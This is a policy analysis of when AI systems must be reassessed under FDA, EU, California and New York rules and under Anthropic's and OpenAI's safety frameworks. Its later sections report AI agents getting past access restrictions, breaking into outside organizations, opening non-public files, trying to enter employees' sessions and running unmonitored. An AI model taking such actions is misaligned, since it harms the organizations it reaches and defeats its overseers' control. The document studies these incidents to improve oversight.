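A plan, like other change-based triggers, does not ensure that anyone notices when patients have changed. At Michigan in April 2020, annual retraining would have come too late, and a few weeks of COVID-19 records might have been too little data for retraining. A maker could add a condition-based trigger to the plan, such as a review of 200 patient records whenever the share of patients with an alert rises by half. If the review found that the model had become less accurate, the hospital would pause the alerts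 until a retrained model passed the agreed tests.

### The FDA's work on monitoring

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked hospitals, makers and the public, among other things, what prompts them to do additional assessments of AI devices and how they respond when performance declines. It notes that makers test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Comments were due by December 1, 2025. The request was for discussion only and set no requirements.

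In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which can accept open-ended questions and give different answers to similar ones. FDA (2026) describes several possible approaches to monitoring these devices after sale, with more monitoring for riskier devices. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), risk would depend on what the device does, from providing information to acting on its own, and on the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

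According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Patients could get useful devices sooner, and no test before sale can cover every question a patient might ask. But monitoring can replace earlier evidence only if it detects harm quickly and obliges someone to act. The sepsis model shows how hard it can be to detect harm quickly, even when the output is a single number and clinicians can look up the outcome within days. If a device gives written advice, people or other software would have to judge whether each answer was right.

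Many of these devices also run on a general-purpose model from another company. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that device makers may have to monitor that model as well as their own software. To do this well, they would need the supplier to tell them when it changes the model.

The 2026 paper is not guidance either. Comments on it were due by October 19. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing advice on how to proceed.

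## What European and US law requires of frontier AI developers

The general-purpose models inside some of those medical devices fall under separate laws in the European Union, California and New York. Developers who follow the EU's rules must update their safety report when customers start using a model in materially different ways, which is close to a condition-based trigger. The two US state laws rely mostly on reports after serious harm. None of the three specifies how much a model's use has to change before the developer must act.

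### The Code of Practice and the Model Report

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them a year later. Models released before the duties began have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

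A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing makes compliance easier to prove, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls a strong incentive to sign. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, and notes that signing does not exempt a company from the law.

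The Code deals with reassessment in its chapter on safety and security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Before releasing a model, a developer gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable, describes the tests and their results, and states what it assumed about how people would use the model. The tests must match the expected use, including the tools and surrounding software.

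The developer must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification "would no longer hold". In a good Model Report, the developer therefore records the conditions under which it evaluated the model and states in advance which departures from them would matter. This makes the report the nearest equivalent in AI law to a nuclear plant's safety analysis.

### Lighter tests and monitoring

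Throughout a model's life, developers also run quicker, often automated evaluations at "trigger points" they choose (Measure 1.2). The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power a model uses to answer, or what its tools and permissions let it do. These evaluations need not meet the Code's full standards, but their results can lead to a deeper assessment. The developer must explain its choice of trigger points in a document called a Framework, and it gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the document internally.

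METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what such a list might look like. The imaginary developer tests its model during development at these points:

- each time effective compute doubles (this measure usually counts better algorithms as well as more computing power)
- after each phase of post-training
- before new teams get access to the model
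- before the model gets new tools
- before the company uses the model for significant internal operations
- when benchmark results show new capabilities.

METR says the template is not its recommendation. Under the first rule, a tenfold increase in effective compute would lead to three tests, one for each full doubling. Most of these trigger points are based on changes, and none depends on what customers do.

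Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) is meant to detect changes in customers' behavior. The developer must gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, partly to find out whether the Model Report needs an update. The Code gives eleven examples of methods, such as collecting user feedback, paying rewards for reported faults, and analyzing logs in ways that protect privacy. The developer must consider these methods but need not use any particular one.

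The Code requires a developer to monitor its model inside the products it sells itself, but not inside products that other companies build. The developer must document how its model is integrated into AI systems only to the extent that it knows. Anthropic's difficulty in linking separate requests from customers' agents therefore remains, and the largest changes in use could occur where the developer has the least visibility.

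The developer must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, including a variant with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators may find an ability that the developer missed, but they are less likely to find a new pattern of use because they can't see customers' logs.

### When a Model Report needs an update

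Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code gives five examples:

1. One of the conditions that the developer listed in the report has occurred.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or permissions have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
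3. The model's use, or the way companies build it into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
4. A serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
5. Earlier evaluations have become materially less reliable as a guide to real use, or much better methods have become available.

The third ground can apply when the developer has changed nothing and nobody has been harmed, and so can the first, depending on what the developer listed. The fifth could cover a discovery that a model had detected its safety tests and behaved differently during them.

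For an update, the developer must repeat the full risk assessment, but can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. The developer identifies the risks, analyzes each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process.

The deadline depends on what prompted the update. If the developer plans to change a model already on the market, it must finish the assessment and the update before releasing the change. For other grounds, under the Code, developers should finish "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of them. The developer then gives the AI Office the update within five business days of approving it internally. To ease a model's release, the developer can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report.

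Suppose a developer learns on June 1 that customers are using its model in a materially different way. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If the developer runs new evaluations, gets internal approval at once and uses the five days it has to send the update, the AI Office will hear in early July. If the assessment takes until September, the AI Office may not hear until then, and to object it would have to argue that three months was unreasonable.

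The notification deadline thus has the same weakness as the NRC's eight-hour notice, because a slow evaluation delays it. Under the Code, developers are to restrict or withdraw a model if they find its risks unacceptable or expect to soon. But unlike a nuclear plant's license, the Code sets no automatic limit during the assessment.

Even if nothing else triggers an update, a developer must send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and permissions have not changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

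The first exception does not mention changes in use. A developer could argue that an unchanged model needs no six-month update, even if customers now let it work unattended for six hours. The AI Office could reply that the Code's list of permissions and related sources of risk includes the level of human oversight. The safer reading is that longer unattended runs count as a change, but the text leaves this open to dispute. Developers are also least likely to notice changes of this kind on their own.

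The public sees less of the report than the AI Office does. Developers publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

### Incident deadlines under the Code

Reports of serious incidents have firm deadlines (Measure 9.3). The time runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

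| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

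The Code sets no separate deadline for near misses. A near miss can be a reason to update the Model Report, and developers must mention related near misses when they report a serious incident. The Code also asks developers to keep records before anything goes wrong, because information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered or lost by the time developers learn of it.

### "Substantial modification" in the AI Act

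The AI Act has a separate trigger for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before sale, the provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's safety requirements. The system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

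If a company sells software for ranking job applicants and then adapts it to recommend which employees to dismiss, the change is a substantial modification unless the first assessment covered that purpose. If the software keeps learning after sale, changes that the company expected and described in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exemption is much like the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

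The trigger requires a change to the system. If the same software starts receiving applications from a country with different schools and job titles, its accuracy may fall even if no one has modified it. The Michigan sepsis model had a similar problem when the mix of patients changed.

The trigger also does not apply to general-purpose models as such. Under Commission guidelines quoted by METR, anything a developer builds from the same large training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, not a new model. The continuing duties to assess the model and, under the Code, to update its Model Report therefore have to cover later changes.

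The high-risk rules do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law delayed them until December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers "frontier models", which are those trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in the AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

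These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

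The change-based part of the law applies when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer must publish a report by the time of deployment, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

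A separate duty covers a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

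The developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must report to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Only the last type of incident can occur before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers and nobody is hurt, the EU Code can require a report within five days, but California might not require any report unless the agent deceived its own developer or the harm came from a catastrophic risk.

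Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could reveal a change in how a company uses its own models, but they are due on a schedule, and the law does not require a new assessment when internal use changes.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited" and questions whether a law based on disclosure is enough for catastrophic risks. The criticism is fair when applied to reassessment. The law usefully makes a developer explain its criteria and follow them, but a developer could publish criteria that don't cover customers' behavior.

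### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025, and the legislature passed a negotiated amendment the following March. According to Pozza, Scott and White, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text repeats most of California's definitions almost word for word, including the four kinds of critical safety incident.

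The main difference is that a developer must report an incident within 72 hours. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second starting point prevents a developer from postponing the report by continuing to investigate, though lawyers may still argue about which one applies in a given case. The rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

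New York also requires a developer to get its regulator's agreement to submit summaries of internal risk on a schedule other than every three months, while a California developer only has to specify its schedule and tell the state. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include failing to report an incident and failing to follow the company's own framework.

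That last penalty makes published promises more credible, but it also discourages precise ones. A court can easily check whether a developer kept the promise "we will reassess if more than 1% of runs exceed one hour", so that promise carries much more legal risk than "we will reassess after significant changes".

Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. This will make it hard for outsiders to tell whether developers are interpreting the definitions too narrowly.

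### The triggers side by side

| Provision | Kind of trigger | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: quick tests at trigger points | Mostly change-based, chosen by the developer | Set by the developer | AI Office receives the list of trigger points |
| EU Code: a condition listed in the Model Report occurs | Condition-based, if the list covers operating conditions | Reasonable time, then 5 business days after approval | AI Office |
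| EU Code: material change in use or integration | Condition-based; change-based if the developer plans it | As above; before release if the developer changes the model | AI Office |
| EU Code: material change in capabilities or tools | Mostly change-based | Before release of a planned change | AI Office |
| EU Code: earlier evaluations lose validity | Condition-based in effect | Reasonable time, then 5 business days after approval | AI Office |
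| EU Code: serious incident | Incident-based | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| AI Act: substantial modification of a high-risk system | Change-based | New assessment before the modified system goes on sale or into use | Depends on the system |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: new or substantially modified model | Change-based | By the time of deployment | The public |
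| SB 53: critical safety incident | Incident-based | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if danger is imminent |
| RAISE Act: critical safety incident | Incident-based | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if danger is imminent |

All the condition-based triggers in the table come from the EU Code. Suppose all three sets of rules cover the model behind the earlier coding agent, which its developer tested on runs of up to one hour. In May, customers' scripts run the agent unattended for six hours. If the Model Report lists runs of more than an hour as a condition that would undermine its conclusions, the developer can check its logs to see whether such runs have occurred. If the report doesn't list them, the developer has to decide whether use has changed "materially". Nobody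 has modified the model, so neither US law requires a new assessment unless the developer's own framework does.

In July, the agent deletes a customer's records. The EU Code requires a report within 15 days if the loss counts as serious harm to property. The deletion is very unlikely to be a critical safety incident under the US laws.

### Does "material" need a number?

Critics most often complain that the key words in these rules have no clear meaning. The EU Code's glossary defines "near miss" and "appropriate" but not "material". The developer is the first to judge whether a review is due and, like NASA's shuttle managers, bears the cost and delay if it decides that one is.

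The Code has safeguards against self-serving judgments. It requires an update when there are reasonable grounds for one, so the AI Office can argue that a developer should have acted even if the developer sincerely disagreed. The developer must also check whether its whole justification still holds by comparing the model with the last full assessment, so that small changes are considered together. The two US laws let the developer choose what to compare the model with.

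One accepted way to comply with the Code's provisions on who decides is to give at least one senior executive the job of monitoring risk, with no responsibility for research or products. That executive is under less pressure to find that a change is immaterial, but still works for the company.

These safeguards help most once the AI Office knows that something has changed. If a developer notices longer runs in its logs and wrongly decides they are immaterial, it does not have to send the office anything at the time. The office may learn of the change only from the next six-month report, if one is due, or from an incident.

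Defenders of flexible wording reply that fixed numbers go out of date, as the EU's own threshold may. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that the rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies. They warned in 2025 that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, because some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. To keep its law up to date, California requires its Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year from 2027.

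Developers can also game fixed thresholds. If the law required a review of any run longer than an hour, a developer could end each run after 59 minutes and start another with the same task. A threshold based on training compute also doesn't capture improvements from letting a finished model use more computing power for each answer.

These are good reasons not to write such numbers into a statute, but they are much weaker reasons to reject numbers that the developer proposes for its own model and revises with each report. The Code already requires developers to define measurable risk levels, mainly in terms of capabilities. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praises this because companies have to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, rather than use their discretion around the time of release. In the article's example, METR sets one level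 at the point where a model solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

Developers could treat changes in use the same way, by adding numerical limits to the conditions listed in the Model Report. The general duty to act on material changes would still cover attempts to stay just under a limit, as in the 59-minute example, and changes nobody had foreseen. The AI Office could compare limits across companies' reports and question any that looked too lenient. The Code permits all of this but doesn't require a number for any condition of use, so a cautious legal department has good reason to leave the numbers out.

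In a comment on a draft of the Code, filed in the German Bundestag's lobby register, critics objected to reporting every six months. They said it would divert safety researchers into "producing redundant documentation", and proposed updates only after "major shifts in a model's risk profile", which would have given developers even more discretion. The concern about wasted effort is reasonable, and the final Code's exceptions partly address it. But without any fixed date, a developer that overlooked a shift, or decided that it wasn't major, would have no later deadline for looking again.

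### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The earlier date fits the evidence better, because August 29 was a Saturday and Euractiv reported in August, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had first used its powers that week.

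The Commission sent two sets of requests, according to Mondaq. One set, sent to developers of advanced models, covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data. Arab48 reports that the inquiry to more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, but Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more accurate. The Commission did not name the recipients at first.

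In October it became known that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests from the EU AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says the requests followed incidents that summer in which the companies' AI agents broke into other organizations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. The requests were a response to these incidents, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said they also dealt with "monitoring how models are used".

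A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the maximum fine for failings such as poor safeguards at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. It may not, because the break-ins happened during tests and many of the rules center on models that are on the market. But the Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its large training run and require risk assessment from then on. If the Commission's view prevails, developers will have to treat their own tests as conditions that can call for reassessment.

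It is unclear whether any developer has yet updated a Model Report because customers changed how they used a model. Outsiders could easily have missed such an update, because the full report goes only to the AI Office and the public summary may leave out the reason. The replies to the Commission's questions about monitoring could show whether developers have noticed such changes in use and how they responded. The public would learn the answer only if the Commission published at least the number of updates and the reasons for them.

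## AI agents outside their tested conditions in 2026

Frontier AI developers also set their own rules for when to retest a model. Anthropic and OpenAI tie most of these rules to a model's capability or to the calendar, and few to how people use it. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that agents had acted in ways their tests or test environments did not account for.

### Anthropic's move away from training compute

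Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Its first version, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), since revised, Google DeepMind similarly planned tests for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

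In its current policy, Anthropic illustrates a year of progress with a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which together multiply effective compute by nine. At that rate, a fourfold increase in effective compute takes about seven and a half months, so the three-month limit would normally have expired first.

Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy updates that it finished one round of tests three days late. In October 2024 it extended the three-month limit to six months, arguing that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. This is reasonable because a hurried test can miss an ability that a careful one would find. But the longer interval also means a model can gain new tools and training for six months, instead of three, before anyone has to test it again.

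A rule based on training compute leaves little room for dispute and can trigger a reassessment during training. However, it tracks how a developer builds a model, not how people use it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, from July, has no compute trigger. The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analyzed publicly. For a model in internal use, it publishes this analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of runaway AI research than those already analyzed.

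The policy does consider conditions of use. Anthropic automatically includes an internal model in a Risk Report if it uses the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. One of its risk thresholds also depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much access it has to sensitive assets, so a model could cross it by gaining access, without new training. But the rule on separate analyses compares one model with others, so it is unclear whether a riskier use of an already analyzed model would count. The 30 days also start only when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for that, a gap also present in the NRC's later definition of "discovery".

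If Anthropic changes a safeguard that it described in a Risk Report, it generally reports the change in the next report, which may be six months away.

The consequences of a bad result have changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, for example when it has a clear lead over competitors with a highly capable model. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones to set the pace. Even if that is true, a trigger that leads only to a published analysis protects people less than one that also limits the system.

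Capability has become harder to use as a trigger for reassessment. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". In July it revised the threshold again, noting that the threshold had been difficult to apply.

### OpenAI's rule on deployment conditions

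OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to a trigger based on use. OpenAI must test a new or updated deployment if it has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not address. The framework's examples include a "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that means earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Such a change might be letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights or adding major features.

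All of these are decisions by OpenAI, so in practice the rule is mostly change-based. If customers' scripts stretched an agent's runs from one hour to six, someone would have to argue that this was an updated deployment for the rule to apply. The threshold for significance is also very high. The framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm from an agent reading private files falls far below that.

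OpenAI also commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. Such evidence can appear before anyone is harmed, so this commitment could serve as a condition-based trigger, but it has no deadline.

Whether a developer must add protections can depend on how such rules are worded. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" cybersecurity rating, without protections that the framework required against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the framework required these protections only if a model combined high cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

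The text supports both readings. OpenAI's list of safeguards for the High level requires protection against misbehavior for any "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The neighboring description of the risk combines the High level with autonomy, and a separate table on long-range autonomy requires a report on such safeguards when a model has both. OpenAI's reading is defensible, but it made the protections depend on an ability the company had no settled way to measure. In July, OpenAI models that had reportedly worked on their own for days broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune observes that this would seem to meet the condition.

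OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its legal duties in California and the EU. Under this framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". This closely follows the EU Code and could provide a real condition-based trigger if OpenAI listed measurable conditions of use, but the public framework contains no such list. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, which matches the Code's schedule.

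| Rule | What it depends on | When the work is due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Training compute and time | Every fourfold increase; every three months |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports, 2026 | Time | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic, separate analyses, 2026 | Capability or risk of a model | At public release; 30 days after a determination for internal models |
| OpenAI, new models and agents | Capability | Before deployment |
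| OpenAI, changed deployment conditions | Conditions of use, if the change is significant | Before the changed deployment |
| OpenAI, evidence of failing safeguards | State of the safeguards | No deadline |
| OpenAI, justification for accepting risk | Conditions that OpenAI lists itself | No deadline in the rule on recording them |

### The pause of OpenAI's long-task model

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods, because the model had behaved in ways that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company had limited and monitored this use. About two months before the report, it had announced that the same model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

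OpenAI does not list those tests or say how long their runs lasted, but it describes the assumptions behind its older controls. Those controls handled one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. Earlier models also tended to give up at a restriction and return to the user. The new model often kept trying, so the controls had to withstand hours of repeated attempts.

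In one case, OpenAI staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them publicly, getting past a restriction on outside access after about an hour. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The leak was harmless in itself because it concerned a technique for a public contest, but like a leak of customer data, it could not be undone.

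In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, and kept trying after a security check stopped its first attempt.

These incidents triggered the pause. OpenAI does not name any bound that the model had crossed, and it gives no dates for the incidents or the pause. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the model ran before the pause, or whether the company acted after the first incident or only after several.

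OpenAI reassessed the model using new tests built from the observed failures. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. It trained the model to keep to its instructions over long runs, then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the whole-run monitor and other new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low in severity.

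This evidence is useful but limited. OpenAI published no catch rate, and it notes that a replayed run may go differently from the original. Tests built from known failures are also better at catching those failures again than at finding new ones. A fairer test would include long tasks that were not used to design the safeguards.

The "low severity" label should also be treated with some caution. It is plausible for one of the missed cases, in which the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out, and it could have damaged only that machine's work. In another case, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing sessions. It failed, but the attempt might have been serious if it had succeeded. Judging such an attempt by its outcome repeats a mistake NASA's managers made when they counted safe landings without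 asking how near each flight had come to disaster.

By July 20, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in that time. This result applies only to the setting where OpenAI had installed the safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped in that breach.

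### Two delays in numbers

The known dates of two other cases allow a rough calculation of how long discovery and notification took.

An OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on September 10. These dates still need confirmation from OpenAI or the government, so the delays below are provisional.

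The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the other case. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during safety evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's disclosure to July 30. The evaluations went back to April, and a misconfiguration had let them reach the three organizations.

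| Interval | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Event to discovery | 44–74 days | Unknown |
| Discovery to notification | 10–40 days | Unknown |
| Event to notification or public disclosure | 84 days | 91–120 days |

The ranges arise because only the month is known. The two totals also measure different things, since OpenAI's ends with a notice to a government and Anthropic's with a public statement. Anthropic may have told the affected organizations earlier.

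In the Medicare case, between 52% and 88% of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the event. If the company had told the government the day it found out, the notice would still have arrived at least 44 days after the event. A stricter reporting deadline can shorten only the time between discovery and notice. That took at least ten days, twice what the EU Code would allow if the access counted as a serious cybersecurity breach.

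Anthropic's total delay cannot be divided in this way. If the company found the breaches only when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, nearly all of the delay was a failure to detect them. If someone knew in May, it was mostly a failure to report them. Each failure would need a different remedy, so a public incident report should give the dates of both the event and its discovery.

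Anthropic's policy would not clearly have required an early review. A misconfigured test does not make a model more capable, so it would not by itself require a separate analysis. At most, the company would have had to describe, in its next Risk Report, a noteworthy lapse in its safeguards.

### Which triggers would have fired earlier

OpenAI's long-task model would have reached a limit on run length before any other trigger. The company built the model to work for longer than its predecessors, so its first long task would presumably have exceeded any limit based on earlier tests. The model took about an hour to get past the restriction in the contest, so even a one-hour limit might have been only just short enough to prevent that incident. The review would also have had to include long runs, because repeating the existing tests, which had missed the problem, would have achieved little.

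Anthropic's evaluations departed from their intended conditions in a different way. A cybersecurity evaluation normally assumes that the agent can reach only simulated targets, or real ones whose owners have agreed. An alert for any connection to an outside organization could have fired at the first contact in April, whether or not the agent did any damage. But if its list of permitted targets had come from the same faulty settings, the alert would have missed the contact too. A record of network traffic kept by a separate team would have been more dependable.

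A check that would have caught the Medicare access is harder to identify. If the agent's task allowed it to browse the web, visiting a government site was within its normal conditions, and only opening non-public files was a departure. Software can easily count visits but may not be able to tell whether a file was meant to be public. Routine human review might have been more useful. If reviewers had checked a random tenth of all runs each week, they would have had a one-in-ten chance of seeing this run within seven days, and a much better chance of seeing behavior that kept recurring.

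The relevant condition in the Hugging Face break-in was that the agents ran without a monitor. Triggers that depend on a monitor's observations would therefore have been useless. A rule against running highly capable models unmonitored would have applied before the agents did anything, without anyone having to predict what they might do.

After an incident, it is easy to name a condition that preceded it, but the published accounts do not show how often the same condition occurred harmlessly. Many evaluations may contact outside addresses to download ordinary software, and most long runs may end without trouble. Without those counts, nobody can tell whether a proposed trigger would have singled out the dangerous cases or flagged too many harmless ones for the dangerous ones to stand out. The accounts also come largely from the companies themselves and cover only what those companies found.

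One partial check against hindsight bias is whether anyone had identified the condition before the incident. Long unattended work passes, because OpenAI named long-range autonomy in its framework in April 2025, fifteen months before it described the pause. It also warned that a model with both this ability and strong cyber skills might get around sandboxing (isolation from other systems) and monitoring. A special alert for health insurance portals would fail, because this incident is the only reason to add one.

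An earlier alert would not have guaranteed an earlier response, either. The day after Columbia's launch, NASA's engineers saw that foam had struck its wing. In February 2026, critics told OpenAI that its framework required stronger protections, and the company disagreed with them about what the framework's wording meant. A numerical limit on unattended work would have shortened that disagreement, although OpenAI could still have set the limit too high.

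### What OpenAI changed afterwards

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company linked its safety changes both to the break-in and to its finding that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. The Next Web reports that OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which increases the computing power they need by roughly 20%. That increase is substantial and gives product teams a reason to argue for exceptions, so OpenAI would be sensible to treat any exception as a departure that calls for review.

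OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external use. OpenAI now also requires safety cases and monitors all internal deployments in which a model can use tools, and it claims to monitor "most" other settings.

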